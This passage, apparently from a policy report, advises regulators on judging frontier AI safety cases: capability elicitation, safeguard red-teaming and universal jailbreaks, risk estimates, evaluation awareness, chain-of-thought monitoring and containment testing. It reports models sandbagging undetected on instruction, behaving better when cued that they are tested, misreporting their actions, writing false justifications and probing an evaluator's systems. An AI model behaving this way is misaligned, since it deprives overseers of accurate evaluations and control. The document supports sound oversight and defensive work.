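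Other results point to some benefit. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers chose to run an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The planned analysis deserves more weight, but it had little chance of detecting a modest effect.

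The trial ended in August 2025, and most sessions took place before OpenAI released GPT-5. Much stronger models have appeared since. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and real plotters might be more persistent or better trained. On the other hand, participants had a stocked laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

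Computer-based tests of novices had very different results from the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect. An assessor cannot tell from these results whether the two studies differ because laboratory work is a real barrier or because the laboratory trial was too small and its models too old.

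Human uplift trials are rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial among seven developers. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The trial tested only planning, and with groups this small it could reliably detect only large effects.

The cheaper designs should probably come first. If a model fails easy automated tasks even after a serious attempt to make it succeed, a human trial would add little. If it passes them, the developer may still argue that practical obstacles would stop an attacker, but only a realistic simulation or a human trial can support that claim.

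### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from a model. A low score after weak elicitation is little evidence that the model lacks the capability. Goemans and colleagues scale the effort to the threat, so a case about unskilled attackers needs less elicitation than a case about state attackers. At the most demanding level, testers improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of the task. They repeat these steps until they find no more failures with trivial causes and further effort brings little improvement.

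By that standard, even AISI's test was incomplete. It gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), and Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. AISI expects more tokens to produce better results. An assessor should ask for a graph of performance against the number of tokens used. If performance is still rising when the test stops, the assessor should not accept an inability claim unless the margin accounts for attackers who can afford more tokens.

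A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that existing models were very unlikely to be capable of this. As a check, they proposed training the model further on correct solutions, because it is hard for a model to keep hiding an ability it is being trained to use. The check can fail if the examples suit the model badly or the training does not carry over to new tasks. Testers can also compare the model's score with those of earlier and smaller models in the same family, since a score far below the trend would be suspicious.

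OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when told to underperform in tests, could do so without detection, even by monitors designed to catch it. The result shows an ability but is no evidence that the model does this unprompted, since OpenAI gave the instruction. Still, an assessor cannot conclude that a model lacks a capability just because it failed a test and its written reasoning shows nothing wrong. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes failed tests even harder to interpret.

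### Gains after release and faulty test items

A test measures one version of a model at one time. A month after Claude Mythos Preview's launch, AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Six in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the earlier range, so those attempts alone do not prove an improvement. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed it before. A developer who had based an inability claim on the April failure at Cooling Tower would have had to withdraw it in May.

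A safety case could argue in advance that a limited amount of further progress is unlikely to make a model dangerous, and state the conditions that would end this allowance. METR had judged that further small improvements to models like OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. When it later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked whether the new model's improvements were within that limit. It found no critical changes in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools, and a time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes.

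A model that saw a test's answers in its training data will score too high, which makes it harder to argue that the model lacks the capability. A developer may dismiss a high score as the result of such a leak, so an assessor should ask for a new test with fresh items before accepting that explanation. OpenAI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra after the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the replacement, built from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported.

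Broken test items are more dangerous in an inability case because they usually lower the score. A missing file or a scoring program that rejects correct answers makes a capable model look weak. A simple check is to have a person or a stronger model try every item the tested model failed. The assessor should leave out any item that remains unsolved.

### A minimum record for repeating tests

Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to see a report on the elicitation and the transcripts of individual runs. That would let an assessor check the developer's reading of the results, but repeating a test takes more. At a minimum, the developer should hand over:

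- the exact version of the model it tested, access to that version and to one without safety refusals, and a list of differences from the version it plans to release;
- the tasks, with their files, answers, scoring programs and dates of creation, including tasks it considered and dropped;
- the prompts, tools and agent software, and the data and settings for any further training;
- the limits on time and tokens, and the number of attempts at each task;
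- complete transcripts of every attempt, with the model's reasoning, including attempts the testers stopped or discarded;
- the scoring rules, any changes to them with dates and reasons, and the results under other reasonable rules;
- the raw scores of the people who set the baseline, with their experience and pay;
- a list of every other test of the same capability that it ran, whether or not it cites the results.

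For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with its restrictions removed) and the model's unedited reasoning, along with a set-up guide and written answers to questions. But OpenAI had to approve the published text, and METR notes that the company could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

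The assessor should choose which tests to repeat, as ONR's inspectors choose their samples. A small sample can miss rare successes. Suppose the developer reports no successes in 50 attempts at a task. A further 30 attempts will produce at least one success about 96% of the time if the true success rate is 10%, but only about 26% of the time if it is 1%.

Nobody can rerun an eight-week laboratory trial during a review, so for human trials the assessor should ask for the preregistered plan, the anonymised data and the analysis code, and then redo the analysis. The assessor should also check whether the criteria for success changed. For example, after their trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for counting an attempt to produce a virus as successful. They disclosed the change and gave a technical reason for it. An assessor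 needs such a record to judge whether a change was justified or was made to get a favourable result.

### Models that have passed the thresholds

In a growing number of cases, developers no longer claim that their models lack a dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer.

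The August announcement is what affirmative safety would require. OpenAI withdrew its inability claim when the evidence became too weak to support it, weeks before it had enough evidence to say the model had the capability. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Another developer might have waited for proof of the capability, and the definition would have allowed some delay because "many" systems and "hardened" targets are open to interpretation. An assessor should ask a developer to state beforehand which test results would make it withdraw its claim.

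Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the making of known chemical and biological weapons, but does not place it at the next level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two forms in which the company released its September model. Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use form, has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards would be unnecessary if Anthropic could show that the model was unable to do the work.

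Inability arguments still have some use above these first thresholds. Anthropic holds that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its research staff, and METR reached a similar view of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also argue that a model lacks a capability by comparing it with a stronger model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research partly because the model scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. An assessor can accept that reasoning only if the assessment of the stronger model was sound and the tests cover the ability in question. Developers cannot use this argument for the strongest model, because there is no stronger one to compare it with.

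## Judging evidence that safeguards prevent misuse

Once a model is capable enough to help an attacker, the developer has to argue that the protections around it will prevent misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this change from an inability case to one based on mitigations. The developer usually relies on several layers: training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, monitoring that leads to bans, and rapid repair of any weakness found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card lists a similar set. No layer has to be perfect, but together they must keep the expected harm below the risk threshold.

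Perfect protection is probably impossible. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that any finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), the proof does not include a method for finding that prompt, and Vassilev aims to make the search take more resources than attackers have. An assessor should therefore reject a claim that nobody can bypass the safeguards, and ask how much effort a bypass takes and who could make that effort.

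### From red-team effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use the measured effort needed to evade safeguards to estimate risk. Its hypothetical attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In the example, tests have already shown that the model would help these people if it had no safeguards.

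Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered. Members of a red team then try to get the answers from the protected model. The developer records how long each person spends and how many requests they get answered, and scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. Constant bans would slow the red team down, so the developer tells its members when they would have lost their accounts and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The result is a curve for each person relating time spent to requests answered.

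The developer then estimates the yearly risk from the formula

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world without its assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve of the unprotected assistant, which must be a misprint.) Safeguards enter the calculation only as lost time. If an attacker would reach a given chance of success in ten weeks, and getting past the safeguards takes four weeks more, the attacker reaches the same chance in fourteen.

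### An invented example

This example uses invented figures and a simpler calculation than the paper's. Ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. The work takes 50 weeks without AI and 20 weeks with an unprotected model, and 1% of those who finish it succeed. Half of the remaining attackers give up every ten weeks. With safeguards, an attacker can use each bypass for one week before the developer repairs it, and then needs another week to find the next one, so the 20 weeks of work take 40.

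Without AI, about 3.1% of attackers last the 50 weeks, which gives 3.1 expected deaths a year. With the unprotected model, 25% last long enough, which gives 25 expected deaths a year. With the protected model, there are 6.25 expected deaths a year, about 3.1 more than without AI. If the threshold is five extra deaths a year, the developer passes.

| Change to one input | Extra expected deaths a year |
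|---|---|
| No change | 3.1 |
| Twice as many attempts | 6.3 |
| Half of attackers give up every 20 weeks instead of every 10 | 7.3 |
| Each bypass takes half a week to find | 9.4 |
| The first bypass keeps working for the whole project | 20.2 |
| No safeguards | 21.9 |

How much the safeguards reduce risk depends most on how often the attacker has to find a new bypass. A bypass that keeps working delays the attacker by only one week, so the safeguards remove hardly any of the added risk. An assessor should therefore closely examine the evidence that the developer detects and repairs bypasses quickly. Red-team reports usually give the time taken to find the first bypass, which is only part of the information needed to estimate the reduction in risk.

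A red team also cannot measure how long real attackers persist. If half of them gave up every five weeks, the extra deaths would fall to 0.3, so experts could plausibly disagree about persistence by enough to change the result about 25-fold. The result is only proportional to the number of attempts, but experts could easily be wrong about that number by a factor of ten.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether a safety case succeeds. Suppose a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. If the baseline includes that model, the existing risk is 25 expected deaths a year, and the developer's model adds no risk, however weak its safeguards are. With such a baseline, every developer could excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to someone else's. The regulator should therefore set the baseline itself, for instance as a world in which no model of this capability is available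 without safeguards.

### Keeping the estimate current

After release, many more people look for bypasses, and one of them may publish a method that anyone can copy. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working throughout the deployment, with permission to search the internet and buy bypasses on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer would have one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

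The paper tests this deadline with a simulation in which all the safeguards suddenly fail. With its example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month deadline is short enough. The simulation assumes that the new bypass does not change the number of attempts, although an easy method posted online could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. An assessor should ask the developer to rerun the simulation with more attackers. The deadline also does not protect against harm that someone could cause within days, as with some cyberattacks, and the paper does not solve that problem.

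Several other claims in the example case rest only on "expert assessment", including the claims that the harmful requests are representative, that the model's assumptions are cautious, and that the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices. The last claim excludes skilled groups, who might have more patience and better methods, so an assessor should ask for the evidence behind it. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally better than having no model. The calculation is more useful for finding weak points in a safeguard argument than for deciding whether the developer has passed.

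### What AISI recommends and what it has found

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers. The developer states what misuse the safeguards must prevent, and by whom, describes the safeguards, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The document sets no pass mark for that decision. AISI wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess it. The document covers measures that keep other safeguards effective over time, such as repairing them, but not protection against theft of the model.

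AISI also attacks safeguards itself, with the developers' cooperation. It looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that bypass a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says its experts had found one in every system they had tested. They needed about ten minutes and an already public method for one model, but more than seven hours and a newly invented method for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

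*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that withstood attacks by Davies's AISI team for about five hours on biological requests but about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Among different developers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A safety case about biological misuse therefore cannot rely on results from another topic or another company. More capable models were hardly any harder to attack, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes gains in robustness mainly to the money and effort that developers put into defences.

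In 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that AISI could not verify the final version. The six-hour result therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards.

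Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", and automation is making it rougher. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does most of the search for jailbreaks, its cost may be a better measure than hours of human work.

In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI reports measuring the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by running 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented methods, against each of four models. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI concludes that finding one would cost more than $14,200. This slightly overstates the result, because by the rule of three, a $14,200 search that finds nothing rules out only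 average costs below about $4,700. The gap between the models is large on either figure, but the search covered only known methods, and FAR.AI calls the standard it published alongside the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Testing with and without safeguards

An assessor needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards as well as how well the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15%. A capability test alone would have made o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, despite the difference in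 how often they complied. Nor would measuring only compliance have distinguished o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would give an attacker more help if both models' safeguards failed.

Bowen and colleagues did not have access to the models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger the safety filters. They call their cut-offs for high capability and high compliance arbitrary. They want governments to have access to models without safeguards, under strict security, so that officials can check developers' results directly. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project on biological testing, similarly distinguishes tests of a model, of a configured system, of its safeguards and of the people who use it, because each can support different conclusions.

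Bowen and colleagues also criticise safety cases for letting developers skip one of the two tests. Feakins and colleagues quote them as reading the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards to mean that evaluations "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". A developer that had shown its model to be incapable would then never test the safeguards, and a developer with good safeguards would never measure what the model could do without them.

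Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading, because the evaluation of a safety-critical system does not stop at release. They suggest that it may stem from a practice in AI research that they object to, which is writing safety cases only to justify a release. They are right about the standards, but Bowen and colleagues' practical advice does not depend on the disputed reading. The calculation by Clymer and colleagues requires an estimate of how much the unprotected model helps, so a safeguard argument needs both sets of results. An inability argument does not need tests of the safeguards at first, but the developer will need them as soon as the safety margin runs out.

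### What makes red-team evidence acceptable

When experts attack a model and fail, an assessor needs to know who they were and what they were allowed to do before giving the result much weight. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with proven skill at defeating safeguards, paying them a wage and a bonus for success, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. They also propose including members of the public through a bounty programme that pays only for success. A regulator should also choose some of the red team itself, because a developer that picks all its own attackers can pick weak ones without anyone noticing.

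The team testing the safeguards should be at least as skilled, on average, as the attackers in the threat model, and have at least as much money, information and time. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. If the team had a few days and real attackers will have months, an assessor should not accept the team's failure to break the safeguards as strong evidence that they prevent misuse.

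Red-teamers should be free to phrase requests as they like and to start with the easiest, even though a real attacker would need answers in a particular order. Red-teamers who already know the right answer have an advantage over novices, because they can tell when the model is wrong. That makes the test stricter than reality, which is acceptable if this is noted in the report. The developer should not train its filters on the red team's attacks, except through the repair process it will use after release. Otherwise the filters may learn to stop only these red-teamers.

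The developer and the testing team should agree on when the test will end before it starts. If it stops on the planned launch date, the result depends on the company's schedule as much as on its safeguards. By the rule of three, 300 hours of work without a bypass show only that finding one takes at least about 100 hours on average. People could put that much effort into attacking a widely used model very quickly, and if one of them succeeds and publishes the method, others can use it.

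They should also agree on what counts as a failure. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, government bodies, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says none of them found a universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had used a narrower bypass to find software flaws, and it restricted access to the model. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The earlier tests may have been sound, since finding no universal jailbreak does not rule out narrow ones. An assessor should also ask for a record of every partial success and what it would let an attacker do.

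A shared scale would make such reports easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted one for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale gives each jailbreak zero to three points on four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the method applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores zero for capability if it offers nothing beyond existing tools. The baseline is again a problem, because the same jailbreak will score lower as unprotected models improve. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

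After a repair, someone other than the developer should test the whole system again. AISI shares the problems it finds with the companies, and Davies says in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that they "try to fix it, report something back to us", but a company's report does not replace a retest. Anthropic answered the Fable 5 bypass with a new filter, which it says blocks the method in more than 99% of test cases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). If the filter stopped 99% of attempts and an attacker could make 100 independent ones, at least one would get through about 63% of the time. Monitoring and bans affect whether an attacker gets 100 attempts, and a test of the filter alone leaves them out. CAISI worked with Anthropic on the improvements, so a regulator would want a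 different team to retest the system.

The evidence must also match how people will access the model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends a separate assessment for each major form of deployment, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. For example, customers who are allowed to train a model further can weaken its refusals. The report also notes that most current evaluations test the safeguards built around the model itself and leave out access controls and monitoring after release, which accounted for most of the difference in the invented example.

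### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these protections. AISI explains that anyone with a copy can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any filters. The developer cannot repair or recall copies on other people's computers, so a promise to correct problems within a month is worthless. An assessor should treat the published model as unprotected, which in the invented example means 21.9 extra deaths a year instead of 3.1.

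The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs a different argument. It can claim that the model is unable to cause serious harm, provided its tests include the further training a determined attacker could do. Because the release is permanent, the safety margin has to cover years of better tools and methods, whereas a hosted model's margin only has to last until its next review.

Some developers may remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training could undo it. An assessor should therefore ask for the results of attempts to restore the missing knowledge and an estimate of what those attempts cost.

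A developer could also argue that society can withstand the misuse, for instance because operators have already fixed the software flaws that the model could exploit. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their example, but their formula can represent it as a lower chance of success or less damage. The defences would have to be in place before the release, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if they arrive late.

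Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on a hosted model can keep an ability away from attackers. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI calls this gap an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use it to prepare. A developer that counts the gap as a benefit in its safety case should name the defenders and say what they can finish in that time.

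## Judging evidence that a model will behave as intended and stay contained

Besides showing that safeguards stop people from misusing a model, a developer may have to show that the model will not do harm on its own, and that its containment will hold if it tries. This is the hardest kind of safety case to review because a model, unlike a pressure vessel, may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested.

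Researchers call a model "scheming" if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make before continuing: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during use inside the company, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Testing the finished model bears mainly on the second claim, so an assessor needs several other kinds of evidence.

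### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. This makes the test misleading only if the model behaves differently as a result. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the model recognises tests, how often it suspects a test in real use, and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

The newest rates come from an OpenAI study of November 2026, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts in one test and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures exclude any cases where a model recognised a test without writing about it. The problem is probably growing, since the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in the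 blogger Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than for GPT-6 Astra.

There is less evidence about how much behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). peralice calls the work very tentative and tested only the line that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments, so other cues may have smaller effects.

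Suppose, as an invented example, that such a model breaks its rules in 1% of the runs it classifies as tests and in 20% of all others. If it classifies 70% of the developer's tests and 15% of real tasks as tests, an assessor relying on the test results would see a violation rate of 6.7%, while the rate in use would be about 17%. A model that classified every run as a test would distort the results much less, because it would behave the same way in testing and in use.

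### Behavioural tests

A bad result in a behavioural test is stronger evidence than a good one. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Evaluation awareness did not prevent the tests from revealing this behaviour, but if they had found nothing, the assessor would have had to ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

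OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later models from it. An assessor who reviews one of those later models should ask whether the developer trained it on anything resembling the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Such training might correct the behaviour, or it might only teach the model to pass those tests. The assessor would need new tests to find out which, because the model could pass the old ones in either case.

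Results may also fail to carry over for ordinary reasons. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, added that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. A test of one agent is therefore weak evidence of how hundreds will behave together.

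Government staff could repeat a sample of the tests with and without cues that tell the model it is being tested, and build new tasks from records of real use. They should also read transcripts. On a wider set of tasks, peralice found almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most environments, and at first took the few flagged runs for errors by the automatic grader. Closer inspection showed that the model had reported using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

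### Written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a plan that the model's actions do not yet show. If a model writes that it intends to cheat and then cheats, an assessor has good evidence of what happened. Taylor, a researcher at AISI, personally thinks that developers can usually catch today's models deliberately doing something bad, for instance by reading their reasoning, but that this may be much harder with more capable models.

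A harmless chain of thought is much weaker evidence. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded the models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Zaman and Srivastava later qualified the first result, since a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it.

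Convincing reasoning can also mislead a monitor, a program (often another model) that looks for misbehaviour. Exame describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing three violations in a row would be less than 1% at the 19% rate and about 13% at the 51% rate. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or an explanation. In other published tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

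An assessor therefore cannot assume that more information makes a monitor better. Staff could insert known violations into a set of transcripts and count how many a monitor misses when it sees only the actions, only the reasoning, or both. They should include monitors built on another developer's models, since models from one family may miss the same violations. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI says this made its evaluation less effective and harder to compare with others. A government would need the right to refuse such a condition.

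AISI calls the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system its "monitorability". AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might become harder. By December 2026 some of this had begun. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening in AISI's pre-deployment tests. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that shared industry standards include capability thresholds, and that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether models can still be monitored. Under such a rule, whether development continues could depend on the measurements in this part of a safety case.

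### Model internals

Developers can also look for warning signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. After July 2026, OpenAI began running classifiers on the activations at every token and using automated investigators to follow up on alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

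Such a classifier can show that a model's internal activity resembles the examples of misbehaviour in the classifier's training data, but it may miss other kinds of misbehaviour. If it wrongly flagged one token in a million, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day in a training run that produced ten billion tokens a day. Investigators would have to dismiss nearly all the alarms, and might dismiss a real one by mistake. An assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate of the whole process, from the classifier to the human who decides.

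Government staff could also run a blind test, much as Wasil and colleagues proposed, by preparing ten models, giving some of them a hidden goal, and asking the developer to identify which ones have it. A developer who guessed would sort all ten correctly about once in a thousand tries. Taylor thinks current methods can usually find goals researchers have planted, provided the model is aware of them. A goal that arises by accident in training may leave different traces, so passing the blind test is evidence that the developer's method works, but not that a particular model has no hidden goal.

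### Records of training

Frontier developers train models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. A model may learn to earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. Training records can show what the developer rewarded, which is directly relevant to Apollo Research's first claim, but they cannot show what the model learned.

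A single flawed task could undercut the claim, and a developer may use a very large number of tasks. If a random sample of 300 tasks contains no flawed ones, the rule of three implies only that fewer than about 1% of all the tasks are flawed, which could still mean nearly 1,000 out of 100,000. Staff should therefore choose part of the sample deliberately, for example by including tasks on which scores suddenly jumped.

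Assessors should also check what the graders could see. If a grader penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the reasoning but keep the behaviour. In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI advises against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning for this purpose, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards. An assessor can trust a log more if the model could not edit it.

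Records need to extend beyond the model under review, because developers use models to write training data and grade other models, so one model's faults can pass to the next. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to make every such use of a misaligned model traceable. Government reviewers could pick one model that has behaved badly and ask the developer to list everything it produced or graded.

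### Containment tests

A containment test can establish that particular attackers, with certain skills and limited time, failed to escape a particular set-up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers around models in training: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network limits that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers.

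Those models are capable attackers, but they may deliberately underperform, and GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when told to. A model's failure to escape is therefore weaker evidence of containment than it seems. An assessor should want the attackers to include skilled people and another developer's models. Changes to the set-up after the test also matter, because a single new service or network setting can open an escape route that did not exist before.

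In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the government's term for AI). Several are concrete enough for staff to check. Agents should reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. Operators should place hidden tripwires, called "canaries", where an agent could trigger them only by going out of bounds. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.

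Some claims about containment are easy to test directly. OpenAI says it can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An assessor who triggered this shutdown mechanism at 59 random moments and saw it work every time could be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. The mechanism would not stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers, so the developer would also have to show that no model could copy its own weights to an outside computer.

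Government testers also need to contain the models they test. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

### Incident records

Incident records show how a model and its containment performed in real operation. One confirmed escape refutes a claim that escape is impossible. If the log is empty, the assessor has to find out whether no incidents happened or nobody noticed them.

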